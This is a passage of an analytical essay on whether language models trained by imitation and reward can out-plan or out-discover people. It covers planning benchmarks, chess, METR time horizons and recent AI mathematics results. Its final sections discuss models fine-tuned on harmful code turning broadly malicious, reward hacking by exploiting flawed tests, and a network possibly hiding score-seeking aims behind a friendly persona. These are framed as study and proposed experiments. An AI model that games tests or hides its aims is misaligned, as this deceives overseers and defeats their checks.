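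The argument is fragile because it depends on how many skills each passage shows. A passage that shows ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, so 300 billion such passages would have room for about 76 trillion sets, more than nine times the number that exist. The passages fall short again if each set must also appear with a particular topic. With 100 topics, there are 825 trillion combinations of a topic and five skills, and the passages could cover at most about 9% of them.

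Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used this reasoning in *Skill-Mix*. They randomly chose skills such as metaphor or a form of logical argument, then asked models to write a short text on a given topic using all of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. They took this as a sign that it was not just repeating its training text. But GPT-4 had gone through reward training, and language models did the grading.

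A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), gives better evidence about imitation. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues trained smaller models on new texts that each combined only two or three skills, and the models became better at combining four or five. They also became better at combining skills that the researchers had left out of those texts. The models' earlier training had probably included each skill, so what they learned from the new texts was how to combine skills.

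So imitation can produce combinations that are absent from its sources. Most of them are worthless, though. For example, a paragraph about sewing that contains a metaphor and a syllogism is not a discovery. The models in these tests were told which skills to combine, while a scientist has to work out which combination is worth trying. The invented-world experiment with facts from different sources showed that models can struggle to combine facts even when the question determines which ones to use.

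### Patel's challenge

In a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Dwarkesh Patel said that models had memorised a huge share of human knowledge but, as far as he knew, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that a treatment for one condition ought to work for another.

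Amodei replied that a discovery probably takes a lot of skill as well as wide knowledge, and that models were not yet skilled enough. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, later answered that people also miss most of the connections between things they know. That is true, but it explains only part of the gap, because models know far more than any person.

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen suggested that models have nothing like a wandering mind, because they run only when prompted. He proposed a program that keeps drawing pairs of ideas, has one model look for links between them, and has another discard bad links. Checking every pair would take a lot of computation. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, which at 1,000 tokens each would take 500 trillion tokens, over thirty times the amount in Llama 3's training text.

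*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids that search by giving the model the papers to connect. Its test contains 17,000 examples in which a model reads the papers that a later paper built on and predicts the later paper's main insight. A model with 4 billion parameters was trained for the task, and a separate model that estimates likely citations rated its insights above those of its base model in 68% of comparisons. This shows that training improved the model's insights, but not that the model can make discoveries, and choosing the right papers to read together may be much of what the original scientists contributed.

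Events have since weakened Patel's challenge to AI in general. In May 2026, 张 reports, an AI disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance, but one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, which is the kind of connection Patel had asked for. But leading systems go through reward training, so the result doesn't show what imitation alone can do. Testing this directly would require giving a base model the same problems, with as many attempts and the same means of checking answers.

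## Whether imitation can produce better plans than people make

A discovery can follow a thousand failed attempts as long as one passes a check, but someone carrying out a plan in the world usually gets a single attempt, and many steps have to go right in a row. A character could know more than any person and still be bad at carrying out such a plan. The argument from decisive strategic advantage depends on a character that plans better than people. Producing one by imitation is difficult because small errors add up over a long plan, and because text rarely shows how its writers found the plans they describe.

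### How small errors add up

Suppose an imitator makes an error on 1% of the steps in a plan, and the errors are independent. It gets through 10 steps without an error 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and through 100 steps 37% of the time. It gets through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

One error needn't ruin a plan, but the next step is often worse, as *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains. A small error can take the imitator into a situation that the expert never got into, so the training data contain no example of what to do there. That makes a second error more likely, which leads to an even less familiar situation. For example, recordings of good drivers hardly ever show a car heading for a ditch, so a network trained on them has few examples of how to recover.

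Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this can cost. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their result for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation:

J(expert) − J(imitator) ≲ min(H, εH²)

J is the average total score over a plan of H steps, with up to one point available on each step. ε is the chance that the imitator picks a different action from the expert, and ≲ means "at most, give or take a constant factor". The square arises because a longer plan has more steps where the imitator can go wrong and more points to lose after it does. Doubling the length can therefore quadruple the loss, until the whole score is lost. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that a problem with only three possible situations can reach this bound.

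The bound describes the worst case, in which the imitator never gets back on course. The table compares this imitator with one that has a 50% chance of recovering at each step after going off course. Both have a 1% chance of going off course at each step.

| Steps in the plan | Average steps off course, no recovery | Average steps off course, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1.9 |
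| 1,000 | 901 | 20 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 makes the loss about 70 times larger without recovery but only 11 times larger with it.

One way to teach recovery, known as DAgger, is to let the imitator act and have an expert say what to do in each situation it gets into. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), this replaces the H² in the bound with μH, where μ is roughly the loss from one error if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the last column of the table, an error loses two steps on average, and 0.01 × 2 × 1,000 gives the 20 steps in the bottom row. But an error that can't be undone loses everything that was left to gain, so μ can grow as large as H, which brings the bound back to H². The bound therefore improves more for programming, where a bug can be fixed and the program run again, than for a conspiracy, where confiding in the wrong person can't be undone.

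Physical control can be even harder to imitate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary smoothly, as a steering angle does, the damage from an imitator's mistakes can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't help. Tokens are discrete, so this result matters more for robots than for characters in text.

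None of these results shows that an imitator must plan worse than people, because they assume that whatever the expert does is correct. People make errors, and a model sampled at low temperature can avoid the scattered ones. If people made errors on 2% of steps, and a model avoided all of those but made its own errors on 1% of steps, the model would complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, compared with 13% for the people. But if the people had a 50% chance of recovering at each step after an error and the model never recovered, the people would be off course for about 4 steps in 100, and the model for about 37. Over long plans, noticing and repairing errors can matter more than making fewer of them.

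### What finished text leaves out

People mostly publish what worked. A proof in a journal omits the failed attempts that came before it, and the record of a chess game omits the lines that the players considered and rejected. A network trained on such text gets the results of a search but not the steps that led to them, and it gets few examples of someone making a mistake and recovering. Some writing does include the failed attempts and recoveries, such as a forum thread in which programmers try one fix after another, but there is probably much less of it than finished work.

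In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan isolate one part of this problem with a small task. A network receives a map in which several separate arms lead out from a central point, written as a shuffled list of connections between numbered points. It also receives the numbers of the centre and of a goal at the end of one arm, and it has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

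Say the centre is 7, the goal is 88 and the right answer is 7, 12, 40, 3, 88. The path is easy to find backwards, because only 3 leads to 88, only 40 leads to 3, only 12 leads to 40, and 12 connects to the centre. To write the path forwards, the network has to trace it backwards before it writes 12.

Training instead teaches the network a shortcut. When it learns to predict 40, it is already given the correct 12, so it only has to find the connection that starts at 12. The same shortcut works for every later point. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) calls it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The shortcut fails only at the centre, where the network has to guess because several connections start there.

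With five arms, a network that uses the trick predicts the first point correctly 20% of the time and the other three every time. It gets 80% of the points right during training but only 20% of the complete paths right when it writes them itself. A good score on tokens can therefore hide a failure to plan, because very few of the tokens require planning.

In principle, the remaining loss on the first point should push the network to learn the real solution. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that by then, learning it is at least as hard as learning parity, which means telling whether a string of ones and zeros has an odd number of ones. Overlooking a single digit can make the answer wrong, so a partly correct method barely lowers the loss. Hash functions are hard to learn for a similar reason.

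Later work suggests that the failure comes from how the answer is presented during training. In *The Factorization Curse* (2024), standard training reached 50% accuracy on a version of the task, the same as guessing between two arms. Training the network to fill in missing points anywhere in the sequence, using the points on both sides, reached 100%. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept next-token training but changed the text, adding a later point on the path as a subgoal before the path itself. On paths of length ten, a model could then write its own subgoal and complete the task.

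The second result matters more for the dispute about characters because it shows that imitation can teach this kind of planning when the text includes some of the planner's working. Without such help, the difficulty has persisted. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that next-token models still struggle with the task in a test with 200,000 training examples.

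Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same limits might apply to more complex planning. That is possible, but their task is unusually hard to learn because its points are numbered randomly, so nothing about a path indicates where it leads. In most real problems, looking one step ahead helps a little, and looking two steps ahead helps a little more. A character that reasons in words could also write the path backwards first, then copy it in the right order.

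### Why prediction still rewards looking ahead

Suppose a grandmaster sacrifices a queen to force checkmate four moves later. A network that judges moves by how ordinary they look might give the sacrifice a probability of 1%, for a loss of 6.6 bits, while one that calculates the checkmate might give it 90%, for a loss of 0.15 bits. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the general point that training a model only on the next token still rewards it for predicting further ahead, because what comes later is often the reason for the next token.

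This incentive extends about as far ahead as the people in the text could plan. If a position contains a forced win twelve moves long that no human player would notice, a network that gives the win's first move a high probability will predict human play less accurately. Finding the win might still help the network predict who wins the game, or how a player will react after reaching it by accident. So training gives the network some incentive to look further ahead than the people it learned from, but a character that plays as they did won't use what the network finds.

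Training also rewards preparing for later tokens. In a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, the computation for each token can use results computed at earlier tokens, so training adjusts the early computations to be useful later as well. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower". A model starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location as soon as it reads the name, although the next word is almost certainly "is", which doesn't depend on those facts.

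The essay also describes an informal experiment on how much this preparation helps. Researchers trained four ordinary networks and four in which training could not adjust early computations for the benefit of later tokens. The networks had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The restriction barely hurt performance in the smallest network and hurt it more in the larger ones. The researchers had no figures to share and warned against treating the result as strong evidence.

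Researchers at Anthropic found a clearer case in 2025, when they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit", and the line it wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". The model had chosen an endpoint and worked towards it, which the networks in the path-finding task failed to do.

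However, a couplet is a very short plan, and the model had gone through reward training. Rhymes are also common in text, and a network can use partial knowledge of them. The result refutes the claim that a model that writes one token at a time can't look ahead, but it doesn't show how far ahead a model can look.

### A chess network that learned from an engine

Chess allows a stricter test of how much planning fits inside a network. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program uses the network to evaluate every legal move and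 chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching through the opponent's possible replies.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, counting only solutions in which every move was right. Memorization can't explain the puzzle score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

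The network remained well below Stockfish, the program it was trained to imitate. Ratings earned against people and against programs aren't comparable, so this comparison uses only games against programs. In those games, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2713, with Stockfish given the same thinking time it had used to produce the estimates. By the usual rating formula, Stockfish would score about 92% of the points in a match between them. Ratings rose with network size, from 2054 at 9 million parameters to 2156 at 136 million and 2299 at 270 million, but Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap might take better designs or training methods rather than still larger networks.

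The chess network rated 2895 was trained on positions from human games, but it learned a superhuman engine's evaluation of every move, not which moves the players chose. Its rating therefore doesn't prove that imitating people can produce better play than theirs. The network ended up weaker than the engine, which fits the proof that a perfect imitator does no better than its best source. There is no such engine to copy for politics or war.

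The experiment does show that a network can learn the results of a long search and reproduce many of them without searching. An imitator of people might likewise learn to see at once what took its sources hours to work out, and could then use the time saved to search further. Ruoss and colleagues' tournament indicates how much the extra search might add, because it included two chess programs, Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, with and without search. Both had learned by playing against themselves.

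| Program | Search while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, position-judging network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, position-judging network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search added 478 rating points to AlphaZero's network and 440 to Leela's. If search helped a network trained on human play as much, the network with search could plan better than the people it learned from, even if the network alone judged each position no better than they did.

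Planning by search is unusually easy in chess, because the rules determine exactly what each move leads to. A character planning a political campaign would have to imagine how people would respond, then judge the imagined results using what it had learned from text. A wide search finds the plans that look best by that judgement, including plans that look good only because the judgement is wrong. For example, if a character had learned how guards behave from thrillers, considering a thousand break-in plans instead of two would make it more likely to choose one that works only against fictional guards.

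### How long a task models can finish

The best-known measurements of AI systems on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It has skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model that can use tools, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, task length is how long the task takes a person, not the model. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

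*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of several models up to Claude Opus 4.6. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gives a rough figure for Claude Mythos Preview. The latest value comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which repeats it from the news site The Information.

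| Model | Released or measured | Length of task completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | roughly 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The recent values are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR called anything above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was then using. METR (2026) also estimated that correcting errors in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*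 (2026). The new evaluation added much longer tasks, and Faisal reports that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

A planner that succeeds half the time would be of little use to anyone who gets one chance, so the 80% horizon is more informative here than the 50% horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about a quarter of the 50% figure.

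Compounding error would produce a gap of about this size. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5), and its 99% horizon would be 1.4%. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also reports that models seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge and skill needed for single steps.

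But failures aren't spread evenly across tasks. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Many failures therefore come from something the model can't do, rather than from bad luck at some step. METR hasn't measured 99% horizons, because that would take many more tasks.

Critics object that the tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, no task involves another agent, and very few penalize mistakes. No program could score a plan to gain power over people, the plan's opponents would adapt, and a single visible mistake could end it.

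Figures from inside AI companies are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates had risen quickly, from 23% and 13% in March 2026. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. His OpenAI figure is higher than the one OpenAI's data give directly because he adjusted for unclear instructions and broken tools.

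METR's time horizons are weak evidence about whether a model plans better than people, because METR bases most of them on tasks that people have completed. Its November evaluation came closer to testing judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a plan is more like these tasks than like fixing a program that either runs or doesn't.

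Much of a model's planning also seems to depend on writing its reasoning down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without any written reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the figure can't be compared directly with a work week. It is still far more unwritten reasoning than a rhyme requires, and it came earlier than forecast. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

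These figures can't show how much imitation alone contributes to planning, because every model in the table had also gone through reward training. The timing suggests that much of the improvement came from rewards. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, and links the faster pace to increased spending on reinforcement learning. METR (2026) measured a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America also credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. To find out how much of the planning ability came from text, researchers would have to give the same tasks to a base model and to the reward-trained model built from it.

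## What reward training adds, and whether a character remains

The proof that a perfect imitator can't beat its best source doesn't apply to a reward-trained model, because rewards reinforce any output that scores well, even if nobody has produced anything like it. Researchers disagree about how much new ability rewards give a language model in practice, and about whether a model that gains ability this way is still playing a character.

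### Learning from scores

In a simple form of reward training, a program has the model attempt a problem several times and scores each attempt. It then adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and those with below-average scores become less likely.

This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the program draws 16 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. If all 16 fail, every attempt scores zero, none is above average, and the model learns nothing. For a problem that the model solves one time in ten, the chance of at least one success is 81%. Imitation training still matters because it determines which problems a model initially solves often enough to learn from. As the model improves, it may begin to learn from harder problems.

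The Go program AlphaGo learned first by imitation and then by reward. DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning, and the resulting network beat the one trained only on human games in over 80% of games. When AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, it estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would choose that move. It played the move anyway because its search and its estimates of who would win indicated that it was a good move.

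At least in Go, a program can become superhuman without any human examples. AlphaGo Zero, which followed AlphaGo in 2017, was given only the rules and started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse.

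A language model couldn't start from nothing in the same way. If it wrote random tokens, it would almost never produce a sentence, let alone a correct proof, so there would be almost nothing to reward. Developers therefore first train it to imitate text, and the dispute is about how far rewards can then take it beyond what it learned by imitation.

### One attempt or a hundred

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

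pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5%, the chance is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 99.4% for a hundred.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) used this measure to compare reward-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts.

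An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a test has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. On each attempt, the base model solves an easy problem 40% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. Reward training raises the success rate on easy problems to 90% but lowers the rate on hard ones to 0.1%, because the model now nearly always uses the methods that worked on easy problems.

| Attempts at each problem | Problems the base model solves | Problems the reward-trained model solves |
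|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 60 |
| 100 | 95 | 64 |

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the reward-trained models used, and concluded that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". In these experiments, rewards made existing abilities more reliable, but training a model to imitate a stronger teacher gave it new ways of reasoning. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Silver and Sutton's argument.

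Some of the base models' success with many attempts could be luck. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including it. The finding about reasoning partly answers this objection, because it concerns the steps as well as the final answers.

The word "bounded" is a bigger problem, because a language model with unlimited attempts would eventually write every proof. A bound is therefore only meaningful for a number of attempts that somebody could make. If a proof had 1,000 steps and a base model got each one right 90% of the time, it would complete the proof about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. If reward training raised its accuracy to 99.9% per step, it would succeed 37% of the time. Completing the whole proof would be a new ability for practical purposes, even though the base model could usually manage any single step.

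Later experiments support this reply. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model with rewards on varied tasks for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed at no matter how many attempts it made. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues tested whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They taught a model some invented functions for rearranging text, then rewarded it for working out the result of applying one function after another. The model then handled longer chains of functions than any in its reward training. Imitation training on the same problems did not have this effect.

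The disagreement continued in June 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which takes the opposite side. A curriculum presents easier problems before harder ones, which should help because a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Yue and colleagues were probably right about the usual training methods of early 2025, but their result doesn't seem to hold generally. Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat the comparison on the strongest models, because the companies rarely release the base versions.

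The one-attempt score matters more for a character that gets only one chance to carry out a plan. Even if rewards only made a model use its best methods every time, a character that succeeds 54% of the time is a more capable planner than one that succeeds 25% of the time.

### Problems that people had not solved

Mathematics allows a direct comparison with what people have achieved, because some problems have stayed open for decades and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language, such as Lean.

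The 80-year-old Erdős conjecture disproved in May 2026 concerned the planar unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart when n points are placed on a plane (OpenAI, 2026). Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It applied known tools where nobody seems to have applied them before. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

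Wood's explanation suggests one way rewards can help. A perfect imitator of mathematicians would share their belief and so would seldom look for a counterexample. But a checker gives full marks to a valid counterexample, however unlikely the experts thought it was.

*A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes a smaller result in more detail. Gowers, a Fields Medalist, gave the model questions about adding numbers from a set. Adding any two members of {0, 1, 2}, allowing repeats, gives five possible totals, while {0, 1, 3} gives six. Mel Nathanson had asked how large the numbers must be for sets of a given size to produce every possible count of totals. For sums of two numbers, his method needed numbers that grew exponentially with the size of the set. In 17 minutes, the model found a method in which the numbers grow only with the square of the set's size.

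The harder version involves sums of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, had built suitable sets from chains of powers such as 1, 4, 16 and 64, which grow exponentially. The chains are useful because they make some sums coincide, as when 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. The model replaced each chain with many separate pairs, u and 4u, and chose values of u that produce few other coincidences. This keeps about half of the useful coincidences without exponential growth.

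The model found the idea in less than an hour. Rajagopal called it original and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. Gowers, who contributed no mathematics himself, judged that the work would make a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis, though it relied very heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. So the result was new, but a good student who had studied Rajagopal's paper might have found it. Gowers also observed that when a model's argument looks clever, mathematicians often find precedents for it.

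These successes don't show how often models fail. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a test designed to measure the failure rate. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. A solution counted only if it passed a check in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

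With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, but succeeded only once in three attempts at each of two others. If the true success rate on such a problem is one in three, a single attempt will usually fail, but at least one of three attempts will succeed about 70% of the time. Astra also made 172 unsuccessful attempts at the remaining problems, mostly two to five for each. That doesn't prove it couldn't solve them, since a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time.

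No solution existed when the models trained, so Astra can't have recalled one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that models could consult 476,000 mathematics papers and use software for calculation. But the Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary research. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a large release by OpenAI.

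### OpenAI's manuscripts and how far others have checked them

That release came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts claimed progress on 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew three within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

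About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that results without a Lean version may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but some to contain potentially serious errors. Correct results may also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal check.

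Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. If there were at least 2,000 failures, the model made progress on fewer than 16% of the problems it tried. That would still be remarkable for open problems, but the system would be succeeding by trying many things and keeping what works.

A Lean check also doesn't show that the written paper matches the checked proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the result probably stands, but mathematicians can't rely on the paper to explain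 it.

On October 26, OpenAI announced three further results, including a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. It withheld a 1,147-page proof about the theory behind particle physics while five physicists decided what to do with it. They want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it, so for now the proof is weak evidence.

People also contributed more to some of these results than the headlines suggest. According to Scientific American, the general approach to Navier–Stokes came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents were involved, and OpenAI says its staff passed useful ideas from some groups of agents to others. The agents took about 88 hours. Because a large organisation of characters with human managers achieved this result, it is weaker evidence of what any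 one character can do.

Even so, reward-trained systems have now solved problems that everyone who had tried had failed to solve. No one yet knows how much of that success comes from rewards, and rewards may not work as well on long-range plans, which no proof checker like Lean can check.

### A character that training selects

If a model proves a theorem that no person could prove, the assistant that presents the proof seems more capable than any of its human sources. Whether the ability belongs to that assistant depends on what reward training does to the model.

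According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a network learns to simulate characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* stresses that, on this account, later training does not create a new entity from scratch. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* adds that humanlike behaviour seems to be the default, and the company says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't humanlike.

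One piece of evidence is that models trained on harmful computer code became malicious in other ways too, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for harmful code (summarised in *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior*, 2026). According to the persona selection model, this happens because the models infer a character from their training examples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant inserts harmful code half the time, while a helpful one does so by accident one time in 1,000. After one example of harmful code that nobody asked for, the probability of malice rises to 83% by Bayes' rule. If the user had asked for harmful code to use in a security lesson, both kinds of assistant would probably have supplied it, and the probability would stay near 1%.

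This view doesn't limit how capable the Assistant can become. "Refines" could include teaching it to prove new theorems, much as practice makes a student better at mathematics without changing who the student is. The view does predict that the Assistant's aims will resemble those of some recognisable kind of person, even when its ability doesn't.

### An agent with a manner of speaking

On the rival view, reward training builds an agent whose real tendency is to get high scores, and the friendly character is only its manner of speaking. Some people picture this as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a smiling mask. On this view, the model speaks politely because polite answers score well, and its ability and any aims it has belong to the whole network rather than to the character.

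AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from rewards and had no human characters to choose from, so the persona selection model does not apply to it. A base model is at the other extreme, with no reward training. Today's assistants lie between the two, and each view may be right for a different amount of reward training.

A common training method shows how the change might happen. Developers often subtract a penalty when a model strays from its original probabilities, so that it doesn't forget how to write sensibly. If π₀(y) is the original probability of an output y, r(y) is its score and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

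π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original probability as the prior and the score as the evidence. Suppose nearly all of a model's replies are ordinary ones that score 0.5, but one in a million is a strange reply that no person would write and that scores 1. The table gives the probability of the strange reply after ideal training.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Probability of the strange reply |
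|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.03 | 95% |

With the stronger penalties, training mostly selects among things a human character might write, but with the weakest, the model's replies depend almost entirely on the score. Real training may never reach that point, because the program can't reward the strange reply until the model produces it, which would happen about once in a million attempts.

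### Evidence that would separate the two views

The harmful-code result fits the persona selection model well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers trained those models to imitate examples of code rather than to earn rewards. In a closer test, developers could reward two models for passing programming tests by exploiting mistakes in the tests, with prompts that permit this for one model and forbid it for the other. If training selects a character, the model that cheated against instructions should become less honest in general, while the one that had permission should not. If training builds a score-seeking agent, both models should exploit any test they meet, with or without permission, and neither needs to become dishonest where there is no score to gain.

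Researchers could also test whether an aim belongs to the Assistant or to the network by having the model write as someone else after reward training. It could write the user's side of a conversation, or continue an old letter that has nothing to do with AI. An aim that belongs to the Assistant should disappear in such text. If the simulated user kept steering the conversation toward tasks that are easy to score well on, the aim would seem to belong to the network.

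The same test is less informative about ability. Models told to answer as Norwegian schoolchildren still answered like capable adults. This is weak evidence that their skill doesn't belong to any one character, because one network produces all the characters and both views allow them to share skills. If a skill gained from rewards appeared only when the Assistant was speaking, even though other characters were trying to solve the same problem, that would be better evidence for the persona selection model.

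A more direct method is to look inside the network. Karvonen made a chess model play better or worse by adding or subtracting a pattern in its activations. Researchers could find the patterns that represent honesty or ambition in a base model's human characters and test whether changing them has the same effect on the reward-trained Assistant. If it does, the Assistant is probably still built from those characters. If they suppress everything that marks the Assistant as a character and the model still acts to get high scores, but in a different voice, that would strongly support the rival view.

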